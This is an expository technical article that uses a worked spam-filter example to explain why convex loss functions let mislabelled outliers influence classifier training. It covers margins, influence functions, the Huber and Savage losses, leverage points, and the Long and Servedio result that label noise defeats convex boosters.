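# Convex and Bounded Loss Functions: Why Outliers Dominate Training and What the Savage Loss Changes

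## Classifier scores, loss functions and kinds of bad data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and ordinary mail. A training algorithm chooses the sorting rule from labelled examples by minimising a loss function, which gives each example a penalty according to how badly the rule does on it. The usual loss functions are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and the penalty they give a single example can grow without limit. Bounded losses, such as the Savage loss, level off instead. Many papers recommend bounded losses for data that contain wrong labels, even though they make training a harder optimisation problem.

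### Scores, margins and the training loss

A simple spam filter might look only at x, the number of links in a message. Its training set has three ordinary messages, with 0, 1 and 2 links, and three spam messages, with 4, 5 and 6. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = wx + b, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Training sets the parameters w and b. With w = 1 and b = −3, a message with 5 links scores +2 and is classified as spam, while a message with 1 link scores −2 and is classified as ordinary. The boundary between the classes is at 3 links, where the score is zero.

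The margin of an example is its label times its score, v = y f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how strong the score is. All six messages have margins between 1 and 3. Suppose someone labels a seventh message, obvious spam with 10 links, as ordinary. Its score is +7 and its label is −1, so its margin is −7.

Training compares candidate classifiers by their average training loss, (1/n) Σ φ(vᵢ), where φ(v) is the penalty for an example with margin v. The natural choice of φ is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average is the error rate. The error rate is very hard to minimise. One reason is that small changes to a classifier often leave it unchanged. In the example, a boundary at 3.1 links makes the same errors as a boundary at 3.0, so comparing their error rates doesn't show which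 way to move the boundary. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that gets slightly more than half of the examples right, even when the examples have yes/no features and a simple "all of these features are present" rule labels almost all of them correctly. A classifier that ignores the features can already get half right by always giving whichever answer is more common. No efficient algorithm can do slightly better than that in general unless P = NP.

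*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes the standard solution, which is to replace the error count with a convex surrogate, a function of the margin that is easier to minimise. Most classical methods use one of four surrogates. The last three columns give the penalty for an ordinary message with no links (v = 3), a message just on the wrong side of the boundary (v = −1), and the misfiled spam (v = −7).

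| Loss | φ(v) | Method | v = 3 | v = −1 | v = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (error count) | 1 if v ≤ 0, else 0 | none directly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − v)² | least-squares classifiers | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | support vector machines | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | AdaBoost | 0.05 | 2.72 | 1,097 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−v)) | logistic regression | 0.05 | 1.31 | 7.00 |

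The squared loss is (y − f(x))², rewritten using y² = 1. Unlike the other losses, it rises again once v exceeds 1, so the ordinary message with no links receives the same loss as a message on the wrong side of the boundary. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, describe such predictions as "too correct" and attribute squared error's weaker results in boosting to this rise. The logistic loss, under the name cross-entropy, is also used to train most neural-network classifiers. Convex losses can penalize the same example very differently. On the misfiled spam, the logistic loss is about 7 and the exponential loss is 1,097.

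Minimising a surrogate is only sensible if the resulting classifier also makes few errors. Let η(x) be the true probability that a message with x links is spam. A score s at that x has expected loss ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s). Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, wherever η differs from one half, the minimising score always has the sign of the more probable class. For the exponential loss, setting the derivative to zero gives s = ½ log(η/(1 − η)). Where 70 per cent of messages are spam, the best score is about 0.42, which is positive and so correctly predicts the more probable class. A convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at v = 0 with a negative slope there, and all four surrogates meet this condition.

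Calibration concerns a classifier that can choose its score at each x separately, but a linear score has only the parameters w and b, so changing the prediction at 10 links also changes it at 4. One bad example can therefore damage predictions elsewhere.

### Convexity, gradient descent and boosting

A function φ is convex if its graph never lies above the line segment joining any two of its points, meaning that φ(ta + (1 − t)c) ≤ tφ(a) + (1 − t)φ(c) for any a and c and any t between 0 and 1. The 0-1 loss is not convex. The line segment from its value of 1 at v = −1 to its value of 0 at v = 1 has height 0.75 at v = −0.5, where the loss is 1.

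What convexity buys is that every local minimum is a global one. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose training has stopped at a point that is lower than everything near it, and suppose that some distant point is lower still. The straight line from the first point to the second goes downhill all the way. The graph lies on or below that line, so there are lower points right next to the starting point, which contradicts the assumption. Sums of convex functions are convex, and so is a convex function of a linear expression. Since the margin y(wx + b) is linear in w and b, the whole average training loss is convex in the parameters. Without convexity, Boyd and Vandenberghe note, a local search depends on its initial guess and gives no information about how far it has ended from the best solution, while the worst-case cost of a guaranteed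 global search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. (In a neural network the score is not linear in the parameters, so the training problem is non-convex whichever loss one picks.)

Gradient descent is the most common way to minimise the average training loss. It starts from some w and b, computes the slope of the loss in each parameter, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. By the chain rule, one example contributes φ′(v)·y·x/n to the slope in w and φ′(v)·y/n to the slope in b. The factor |φ′(v)|, the example's pull, measures how strongly the example moves the classifier through its score. If the training loss is convex and the steps are suitably small, the loss approaches its lowest attainable value.

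Boosting builds a score by adding many weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than a coin flip. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, all examples start with equal weight. Each round fits a weak classifier to the weighted examples, measures its weighted error rate err, and multiplies the weight of every example it got wrong by (1 − err)/err. The final classifier is a weighted vote. On the seven messages, a weak classifier that cuts at 3 links gets only the misfiled spam wrong. Its error rate is 1/7, so that message's weight grows sixfold and makes up half of the total weight in the second round. Friedman and colleagues showed that this procedure amounts to minimising the exponential loss one weak classifier at a time, with each example's weight proportional to e^(−v), its current loss. AdaBoost therefore tends to give mislabelled examples too much weight, as Frénay and Kabán (2014) report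 in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*.

### Wrong labels and corrupted features

Wrong labels are common. Frénay and Kabán cite estimates from the late 1990s that about 5 per cent of entries in real databases contain encoding errors, and experts also make mistakes and disagree. The harm depends partly on where the errors fall, and label noise is usually classified on that basis. Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that a true +1 at x receives the label −1, and ρ₋(x) the probability of the reverse.

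With symmetric noise both probabilities equal the same constant ρ, below one half, for every example. A clerk who now and then hits the wrong key, whatever the message, produces noise of this kind. At ρ = ½ the labels would carry no information at all. (With K classes, the usual convention in recent work such as *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) is to spread the errors evenly, so that each wrong class has probability ρ/(K − 1).)

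Class-dependent noise has a different constant error rate for each class. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, give a medical example. Doctors may confirm a disease in patients by biopsy but use a cheaper, less reliable test on the healthy comparison group, whose labels are then wrong more often.

If the probability of an error also varies with x, the noise is instance-dependent. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to get wrong labels. In the spam example, most mistakes would probably occur at around 3 links. The theory usually needs some limit on the error probabilities. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every x, not just on average, so that the observed label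 always remains informative about the true one.

The features can be wrong too, as when a logging fault records a message with 3 links as having 30. Frénay and Verleysen report that feature noise is usually less harmful than label noise, because each example has many features and only one label, though this can change when many features are corrupt.

These distinctions matter because the word "robust" is used for all of them. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) lists its separate uses for random label noise, random feature noise, unknown class proportions and outliers, and analyzes only random label noise. A loss that handles one of these well may handle another badly.

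### When a wrong label makes an outlier

An outlier is a training example far from where we would expect it given the rest of the data. A mislabelled example is not always an outlier. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of labelling errors in a boundary region where all classes are equally likely. A wrong label there looks like any other label.

Least squares makes the difference easy to calculate, because the best w and b have an exact formula. Fitted to the six correctly labelled messages, it puts the boundary at 3 links. Add a message with 4 links and the wrong label "ordinary", and the boundary moves to about 3.5. The classifier still gets all six original messages right. Now give the same wrong label to a message with 10 links instead. The boundary moves to about 5.7, and the genuine spam with 4 and 5 links passes as ordinary mail. With 20 links it is worse still: w turns negative,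 and the classifier puts all seven messages in the inbox. The number of wrong labels is one in every case. (One bad message in seven is a heavy dose, of course. Among thousands of good messages, the one with 10 links would hardly shift the boundary.)

Under the squared loss, even a correctly labeled message can make the filter worse. Suppose the seventh message is spam and is labeled as spam, but a fault has recorded it as having 30 links. The least-squares boundary moves to about 4.2, and the filter misses the spam message with 4 links. This happens because the squared loss penalizes the seventh message for being "too correct". Under the original score x − 3, it has a margin of 27 and a squared loss of 676, while its hinge, exponential and logistic losses are all practically zero.

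The loss depends on the margin, so distance in x matters only as far as it changes the score. After the first round of AdaBoost in the example above, mislabeled messages with 4 and 10 links would have the same score, since the weak classifier only checks whether a message has more than 3 links. Symmetric noise is as likely to flip the label of blatant spam as that of a borderline message, so it regularly produces examples with large negative margins. Instance-dependent noise that clusters around the boundary mostly produces small negative margins. But Frénay and Verleysen also expect instance-dependent noise in sparse regions, where an expert has seen few similar cases. These regions can be far from the boundary, so wrong labels there can also have large negative margins.

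### The standard argument against convex losses

*Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual argument for bounded losses. Convex losses are unbounded, so they assign large losses to outliers. The outliers then largely determine what the classifier learns, at the expense of the meaningful examples, and the decision boundary can shift enough to seriously reduce accuracy. A bounded loss cannot assign such large values, so it should be robust. The paper's examples of bounded losses include the Savage loss and truncated least squares (squared error with a ceiling).

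*What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) lists many versions of this conclusion from the literature, and they do not all make the same claim. Many cite a 2010 paper by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, which concerns boosting and randomly flipped labels. One quotation stays close to that result, referring to "a large class of convex boosting-type algorithms". Another credits Long and Servedio with showing that no convex loss is robust to label noise, and others mention outliers, which random flips may or may not produce.

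## Why a convex loss cannot limit the pull of an outlier

Convex losses are unbounded, which takes only a few lines to prove, but this doesn't imply that outliers dominate training. Unboundedness is a property of the loss's height, and gradient descent uses only its slope. The standard argument, which starts from unboundedness, therefore describes some convex losses well and others badly.

### A convex loss has no ceiling

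Suppose that φ is convex and slopes downward at some margin a, so that φ′(a) = −m with m > 0. Take any other margin v, and move a small fraction t of the way from a towards v. By convexity,

φ(a + t(v − a)) ≤ (1 − t)φ(a) + tφ(v).

Subtract φ(a) from both sides, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. The left side becomes the slope at a times the distance v − a, which leaves

φ(v) ≥ φ(a) − m(v − a).

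The graph of a convex loss φ never goes below its tangent line at any point a. If the slope at a is negative, the line rises without limit as the margin v falls, so φ does too. For the logistic loss at a = 0, the tangent line has height 0.69 and slope −½, so the loss at v = −7 must be at least 0.69 + 3.5 = 4.19. The actual loss there is 7.00.

The proof requires the loss to slope downward somewhere, and every convex classification-calibrated loss does so at v = 0. Where the loss has a corner, as the hinge loss does at v = 1, any line that touches the graph from below can replace the tangent. The proof also requires that v can decrease without limit. If all scores stay between −10 and 10, the logistic loss never gets much above 10.

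The same inequality holds with the tangent at a and with the tangent at a larger margin b. Adding the two versions cancels the loss values and leaves (φ′(b) − φ′(a))(b − a) ≥ 0, so the slope of a convex function never decreases as the margin grows. If the loss slopes downward at a, it is therefore at least as steep at every margin below a, and an example's pull never weakens as the example gets more wrong.

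On badly misclassified examples, the pull of a convex loss can thus either keep growing or level off. It keeps growing with the exponential loss, where it is e^(−v), and the squared loss, where it is 2(1 − v) for margins below 1. It levels off with the hinge loss, where it is 1 at every margin below 1, and the logistic loss, where it is 1/(1 + e^v), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

Only a nonconvex loss can have a pull that fades away as the margin v falls. If a loss rises steadily to a ceiling as v falls, its pull must fade, because the pull added up over all margins equals the total rise, which is finite. The Savage loss rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as v falls, and its pull shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(2v) at very negative margins.

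### Why the size of the loss is the wrong thing to measure

Adding 1,000 to the loss of every example raises the average training loss by 1,000 for every classifier, so the ranking of classifiers and all the gradients stay the same. But the outlier's share of the total loss can change enormously. Since this change has no effect on training, the outlier's share of the loss can't be what makes it harmful.

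Suppose that 99 examples have a margin of 2 and one mislabelled example has a margin of −5. Under the logistic loss, each good example has a loss of 0.127, or 12.57 for all 99, and the outlier has a loss of 5.01, which is 28 per cent of the total loss. Each good example has a pull of 0.119, or 11.80 for all 99, and the outlier has a pull of 0.993, which is 8 per cent of the total pull. The table gives the same calculation for five losses, with the outlier at v = −5 and at v = −50.

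| Loss | Pull on bad errors | Share of loss, v = −5 | Share of pull, v = −5 | Share of loss, v = −50 | Share of pull, v = −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | grows | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared | grows | 27% | 6% | 96% | 34% |
| Hinge | constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic | nearly constant | 28% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Savage | vanishes | 97% | 0.14% | 97% | practically 0 |

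The standard argument holds for the exponential loss because its slope is the same size as its value, so an outlier with nearly all of the loss also has nearly all of the pull. With the Savage loss, the outlier has nearly all of the loss but barely affects a gradient step, because the curve is almost flat at v = −5. The outlier's loss is almost 1, against a combined 0.03 for the 99 good examples, but its pull is only 0.0002, against 0.126 for the rest. Judging by shares of the loss would therefore wrongly suggest that the Savage loss is more fragile than the exponential loss.

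In the hinge loss row, the outlier accounts for all of the loss and all of the pull, because examples with margins above 1 have neither. Its pull is still only 1, so two good examples with similar features outweigh it once the boundary has moved far enough to bring their margins below 1. In the squared loss row, the good examples at v = 2 are above the target margin of 1 and pull back towards it, which keeps the outlier's share low until it is very far out.

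Limiting an outlier's pull does not limit its share of the total pull. If all the scores double, the good examples have margins of 4 and the outlier has a margin of −10. Under the logistic loss, the outlier's pull barely changes but the good examples lose most of theirs, so the outlier's share rises from 8 to 36 per cent. Under the Savage loss, the outlier's share falls to about 0.02 per cent.

The logistic loss may owe some of its bad reputation to how people plot it. Li and colleagues plot it, as cross-entropy, against the difference between the label and the classifier's output after a squashing function has confined that output to the range from −1 to 1. On that axis, the curve rises to infinity as the difference approaches 2. In terms of the probability p that the classifier gives to the labelled class, the loss is −log p and its slope is −1/p, which grows in size without limit as p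 approaches 0. But training can change p only through the score. The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p) in size, so multiplying the two slopes cancels p and leaves a pull of 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1.

### Influence functions and the Huber loss

Statisticians worked out much of this for regression, where the output is a number and the residual r = y − f(x) takes the place of the margin. A loss ℓ(r) defines an M-estimator, the parameter values that minimise the total loss. In the simplest case, there are no features, and the estimator summarises a list of numbers with a single value. Squared error gives the mean and absolute error gives the median.

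Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what amounts to the derivative of an estimator with respect to the data. Let T(F) be the estimate for data with distribution F. Replace a small fraction t of the data by copies of a single value z, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by t:

IF(z) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t,

where Δ_z is the distribution with all its mass at z. This is the influence function. For the mean it is z minus the mean, so one value of 1,000 added to 99 values that average zero shifts the mean by 10, and a value of 1,000,000 shifts it by 10,000. For the median of standard normal data it is about +1.25 for every z above the median and −1.25 for every z below. How far away z lies makes no difference.

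For a general loss with slope ψ = ℓ′, *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) derives

IF(z) = ψ(z − T) / E[ψ′],

with the average in the denominator taken over the uncontaminated data. The influence of an outlier is proportional to the slope of the loss at its residual, and the height of the loss appears nowhere. Statisticians accordingly put the blame in a different place from the standard argument. *Sharp oracle inequalities for stationary points of nonconvex penalized M-estimators* (2018) attributes the failure of squared error to its unbounded derivative, and *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) identifies a bounded derivative as the property that the classical robust losses share. Several of those losses are themselves unbounded.

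The best-known one is convex. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, looked for estimators between the mean and the median. The Huber loss is quadratic near zero and linear beyond a threshold K:

ℓ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ K, and K|r| − K²/2 otherwise.

The slope of the Huber loss is r up to the threshold K and stays at K beyond it. Huber considered a problem in which a fraction 1 − ε of the errors is standard normal and an opponent who knows the loss chooses a symmetric distribution for the rest. Under squared error, the opponent can make the variance of the estimate arbitrarily large. Huber showed that his loss gives the smallest worst-case variance of all suitably regular losses, including non-convex ones, provided that K solves 2g(K)/K − 2G(−K) = ε/(1 − ε), where g and G are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.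 With 5 per cent contamination, K is about 1.4 and the worst-case variance is 1.26 times the variance of the mean on clean data.

Hampel instead fixed a cap on the influence function and then minimised the variance on clean data. *Short course on robust statistics* shows that, for normal errors, this also gives the Huber loss.

### Redescending losses

Under the Huber loss, a residual of 1,000 has the same pull as a residual of 2. It should probably have less, since it is almost certainly an error. The slope of a redescending loss rises at first and then returns towards zero as the residual grows. By the argument above, no convex loss can behave this way, and *Minimum Distance Estimation for Robust High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) gives this limitation as a reason to use non-convex losses when outliers are large.

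Tukey's biweight is a standard example. Its slope is

ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/c)²)² if |r| ≤ c, and 0 otherwise.

With the common choice c = 4.685 (for errors with a standard deviation of 1), the pull peaks at 1.34, when the residual is about 2.1, and is zero from 4.685 onwards. The loss levels off there at c²/6, or about 3.7. An observation with a residual of 5 therefore has the same effect on the fit as one with a residual of 5 million, at least for small changes to the parameters.

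The Cauchy loss, log(1 + r²), is unbounded, but its slope, 2r/(1 + r²), shrinks as the residual grows, from 1 at a residual of 1 to about 0.2 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. For outliers in y, a bounded loss is therefore sufficient for the pull to fade, but not necessary. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) cites both the biweight and the Cauchy loss as classical alternatives that are more robust than convex losses. Some papers, including *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, reserve the term "redescending" for losses such as the biweight, whose slope reaches exactly zero.

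### Leverage points

Outliers in x, called leverage points, are harder to control. One example contributes φ′(v)·y·x/n to the gradient in w, so bounding φ′ does not by itself bound the contribution. In regression, the influence function splits into two factors, which *Short course on robust statistics* calls the influence of the residual and the influence of the position. The choice of loss controls only the first, and the second grows in proportion to x whatever the loss.

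Suppose we train the spam filter with the hinge loss on the six correctly labelled messages and one obvious spam message labelled "ordinary". If the mislabelled message has 10 links, the best parameters are w = 0.4 and b = −1.4. This puts the boundary at 3.5 links, compared with about 5.7 for least squares, and the filter gets all six correctly labelled messages right. The parameters are the same with 11 links. Above 12 links, the best parameters abruptly change to w = 0 and b = −1, so the filter gives every message the same score and classifies it as ordinary. A message's pull on the score is never more than 1, but a message with 13 links pulls on w 13 times as hard as a message with one link, and the total loss is lowest when the filter ignores links.

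Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans, in *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression*, prove that this weakness is general. They say that an estimator has bounded response if its output stays within a bounded region no matter how a single observation changes. This is a modest requirement, since it concerns only one bad point. When the features are unbounded, no estimator that minimises a non-constant convex loss meets it, even with a ridge penalty (a multiple of the squared size of the parameters).

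Suppose we fit a regression line through the origin with a symmetric loss, then add one point at x = L, y = ML, where M is any wrong slope. The line with slope M passes through the new point and has some fixed total loss C on the good data. A line with any other slope w misses the new point by |M − w|L. Since the loss is unbounded, that miss adds more than C to the total loss once L is large enough, so increasing L brings the fitted slope as close to M as we like.

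This reasoning does not rely on convexity, so it also applies to the Cauchy loss, although a loss that grows only logarithmically may require an extremely large L. The height of the loss does matter here, because the minimisation compares classifiers that are far apart, and the slope at one place is of little use for comparing them. The argument fails if the loss has a ceiling, because ignoring the bad point then adds no more than the ceiling to the total loss. If the hinge loss in the spam example is capped at 2, the original filter with its boundary at 3 links has a total loss of 2 however many links the mislabelled message contains, and no other filter has a lower total. The drawback is that minimising a bounded loss is NP-hard in general, as Yu and colleagues also prove.

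One convex way around the problem is to limit the features. Yu and colleagues note that a convex loss with limited slope tolerates many bad points if the inputs come from a bounded region. Something similar holds for classifiers that use a bounded kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that cannot exceed a fixed value. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, derived bounds on the influence function and concluded that many convex methods of classification are robust. A talk on the same work, *Robustness properties of support vector machines and related methods* (2007), adds that the user must choose the kernel and the loss appropriately for this to hold.

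Another way is to give examples with extreme features less weight. *Short course on robust statistics* shows that the influence function stays bounded if both the slope ψ and the product of each example's weight and the size of its x are bounded. The weights depend only on the features, so the training loss remains convex. In the spam example, suppose each message with more than one link is weighted by one divided by its number of links. The hinge loss then puts the boundary at 3.5 links and gets the six correctly labelled messages right, whether the mislabelled one has 13 or 13,000 links.

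Such weights also reduce the influence of correct examples with unusual features, which may be the only evidence about a rare kind of input. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) illustrates this difficulty with a regression problem. Nearly all inputs are at x = 1/R, a small fraction are at x = −1, and an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the outputs, all at the common input. Absolute-error regression then changes its prediction at the common input by only about η. Because x = 1/R there, the slope w changes by about ηR, and the prediction at the rare input is off by the same amount. The correct examples at the rare input cannot prevent this because they are few and each has a limited pull. The average squared error is at least of order η³R, which grows without limit as R grows. Squared-error regression would give the rare examples more pull as their residuals grew, but it would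 do the same for the corrupted ones. The paper extends the construction to rule out all convex losses for this problem.

### How much the best convex loss gives up

If the features are well behaved and only the errors in y are wild, the cost of convexity can be surprisingly small. Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, calculated it for linear regression with errors that are independent of the features. In large samples, the choice of loss affects the variance of the estimated coefficients only through the factor

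V(ψ) = E[ψ(ε)²] / (E[ψ′(ε)])²,

where ε is the error and a smaller V is better. If the density p of the errors is known, the best loss of all is −log p, which gives maximum likelihood. That loss is convex for normal errors, and then convexity costs nothing. It is not convex for heavy-tailed errors such as those of the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the distribution has no finite mean or variance. The best loss there is the Cauchy loss.

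The slope of the Cauchy loss peaks at a residual of 1 and then falls, but the slope of a convex loss can never decrease. Feng and colleagues show that the best convex loss is the one whose slope has the smallest mean squared difference from the ideal slope, averaged over the error distribution. For Cauchy errors, its slope matches the ideal exactly up to a residual of about 0.43 and then stays constant at about 0.72. It levels off well before the peak because it cannot come back down at larger residuals, where the ideal slope is small. The resulting loss looks much like a Huber loss.

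Its efficiency, the ratio of the lowest possible variance to its own, is 0.878, so it needs about 14 per cent more data to match the precision of maximum likelihood. Other losses compare as follows under standard Cauchy errors.

| Loss | Convex | Efficiency | Data needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (maximum likelihood) | no | 1 | 1 |
| Best convex loss | yes | 0.878 | 1.14 times |
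| Huber, K = 0.394 | yes | 0.878 | 1.14 times |
| Absolute error | yes | 0.811 | 1.23 times |
| Huber, K = 1.4 | yes | 0.69 | 1.45 times |
| Squared error | yes | 0 | no amount is enough |

A well-tuned Huber loss is practically as good as the best convex loss. But the threshold of 1.4, which is right for normal errors with 5 per cent contamination, loses nearly a third of the efficiency here, and the right threshold also depends on the scale of the errors, which is usually unknown. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the loss from the data. They make a preliminary fit, estimate the density of its residuals, compute the best convex loss for that density, and fit again. Their estimator attains the lowest variance possible for a convex loss in large samples, and in simulations its errors were smaller than those of least squares and absolute-error regression, sometimes dramatically. The best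 convex loss still gives up 12 per cent of the efficiency, but every local minimum is global, whereas the Cauchy likelihood typically has several local optima.

However, the figure of 0.878 is specific to the Cauchy distribution, and the efficiency can be much lower for other distributions. Feng and colleagues construct an error density for which the best convex loss has an efficiency of zero. Their setting also assumes that the features are uncorrupted. When features can be corrupted, the theorem of Yu and colleagues still applies, and a single leverage point can ruin the fit from the best convex loss as thoroughly as the fit from any other convex loss. The figure also does not carry over directly to classification, where a wrong label turns +1 into −1 and there is no continuous error density to estimate.

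## How label noise defeats convex boosting, and what is to blame

By the late 1990s, several experiments had found that AdaBoost does badly when some training labels are wrong. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio later proved that a family of convex losses can fail in the same way, even when only a small fraction of labels are flipped at random. Their theorem is correct, but people often cite it as proving more than it does. A later paper attributes the failure to the linear model instead of the loss.

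### AdaBoost on noisy labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared three ways of combining many decision trees into one classifier. AdaBoost reweights the examples after each tree, bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data, and the third method randomises the choice of splits inside each tree. On 33 data sets with no added noise, AdaBoost did best overall. It was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 and significantly less accurate on none.

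Dietterich then took nine of the data sets and changed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives AdaBoost's significant wins, losses and ties against each alternative.

| Labels changed | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomised trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
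| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

These counts are rough. Dietterich warns that the significance test finds differences more often than it should, and he picked data sets on which the methods had already differed. Still, AdaBoost went from never losing to bagging with clean labels to never beating it with 20 per cent wrong labels.

To find out why, Dietterich tracked the example weights on one data set where 560 of the 2,800 training examples (20 per cent) were mislabelled. Those 560 soon carried half of the total weight. AdaBoost's update always leaves half of the weight on the examples the latest classifier got wrong, so a tree that fits the correct labels but not the wrong ones produces this split. On data sets like this one, many of the later trees did little better than guessing.

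The usual explanation was that the exponential loss gets steeper without limit as the margin becomes more negative. Other researchers therefore built boosting algorithms on losses that grow more slowly. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost uses a loss that equals e^(−v) for positive margins and 1 − v for negative ones, so its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Nobody had proved that either algorithm tolerates noise.

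### What Long and Servedio proved

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, asked whether the exponential weighting was the whole problem, and showed that it wasn't. Their theorem covers every loss φ that meets these conditions:

- φ is convex and never increases as the margin grows;
- its slope φ′ is continuous, and φ′(0) < 0;
- φ(v) falls to zero as v goes to infinity.

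The exponential, logistic and MadaBoost losses qualify. The hinge loss doesn't, because it has a corner at v = 1, and neither does the squared loss, which rises again beyond v = 1.

The inputs are pairs of numbers x = (x₁, x₂), each between −1 and 1. The two base classifiers each return one feature, so boosting can only build scores of the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term. The noise is symmetric, so each example counts with weight 1 − ρ under its correct label and ρ under the wrong one, and the booster minimises the resulting average loss. This is the average over infinitely many noisy copies of the data, so it doesn't depend on which labels happen to be flipped.

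The theorem applies to any noise rate ρ strictly between 0 and ½ and any loss that meets the conditions. For each such pair, there is a set of four training examples, two of them identical, that some choice of w₁ and w₂ classifies perfectly. But the weights that minimise the noisy average loss misclassify two of the four, so the resulting classifier is no better than a coin flip on clean data.

In this statement, the data set can depend on the loss and the noise rate, so different losses may need different data sets. The paper defines a booster as tolerating noise at rate ρ if it gets arbitrarily close to an accuracy of 1 − ρ, or better, on every data set that some weighted vote of the base classifiers can fit. Failing on one such data set is therefore enough to show that a booster doesn't tolerate noise at that rate.

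### Three points and the logistic loss

All four examples have the label +1. Long and Servedio call the one at (1, 0) the large-margin example, the two at (γ, −γ) the penalizers, and the one at (γ, 5γ) the puller, where γ is a small positive number. Any classifier with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 gets all four right.

Take the logistic loss with ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. An example with score s contributes

0.9 log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^s)

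to the noisy loss. The slope of this expression is σ(s) − 0.9, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label +1. Each example thus pulls its own score towards the point where that probability is 0.9, which is s = log 9, or about 2.2.

Write a for the score of the large-margin example, p for that of the penalizers and q for that of the puller, so that a = w₁, p = γ(w₁ − w₂) and q = γ(w₁ + 5w₂). At the minimum, the slopes in w₁ and w₂ are both zero:

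(σ(a) − 0.9) + 2γ(σ(p) − 0.9) + γ(σ(q) − 0.9) = 0

−2(σ(p) − 0.9) + 5(σ(q) − 0.9) = 0

In the first equation, the large-margin example has a coefficient of 1 and the others have coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01, so w₁ depends almost entirely on the large-margin example. That example alone would give w₁ = 2.20, and the other three raise it only to 2.32. At that value, the first feature contributes only 0.023 to the scores of the puller and the penalizers, far below their optimum of 2.2, so the rest has to come from w₂.

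Raising w₂ raises the puller's score and lowers the scores of the two penalizers. The puller's second feature is five times as large as theirs, so w₂ rises until the puller is close enough to its target for the opposing pulls to balance, at w₂ = 18.8. The puller then has a score of 0.96 and a probability of 0.72, and its pull on w₂ is 5 × 0.18, or about 0.88. The penalizers each have a score of −0.16 and a probability of 0.46, so both are misclassified, and their combined pull is 2 × 0.44, also 0.88.

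The booster could have raised w₁ instead. With w₂ = 0, a first weight of 220 would give the penalizers and the puller their ideal score. But the large-margin example would also score 220, and each of its flipped copies would have a logistic loss of 220. The average loss would be about 5.7, compared with 0.568 for the solution with w₁ = 2.32 and w₂ = 18.8. No linear classifier that gets all four examples right has an average loss below about 0.588. Long and Servedio describe this as a forced choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses.

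The classifier makes errors because training keeps w₁ small to avoid huge losses and then has to fit the other points with w₂. No example has a margin below −2.32 under the final weights. This differs somewhat from the standard argument against convex losses, in which outliers with huge losses dominate training.

Other convex losses give the same two errors on the same data, including two losses that the theorem doesn't cover.

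| Loss | Meets the conditions | w₁ | w₂ | Score of puller | Score of penalizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | yes | 1.13 | 10.4 | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| MadaBoost | yes | 2.41 | 14.5 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Logistic | yes | 2.32 | 18.8 | 0.96 | −0.16 |
| Hinge | no | 1.00 | 19.8 | 1.00 | −0.19 |
| Squared | no | 0.82 | 8.80 | 0.45 | −0.08 |

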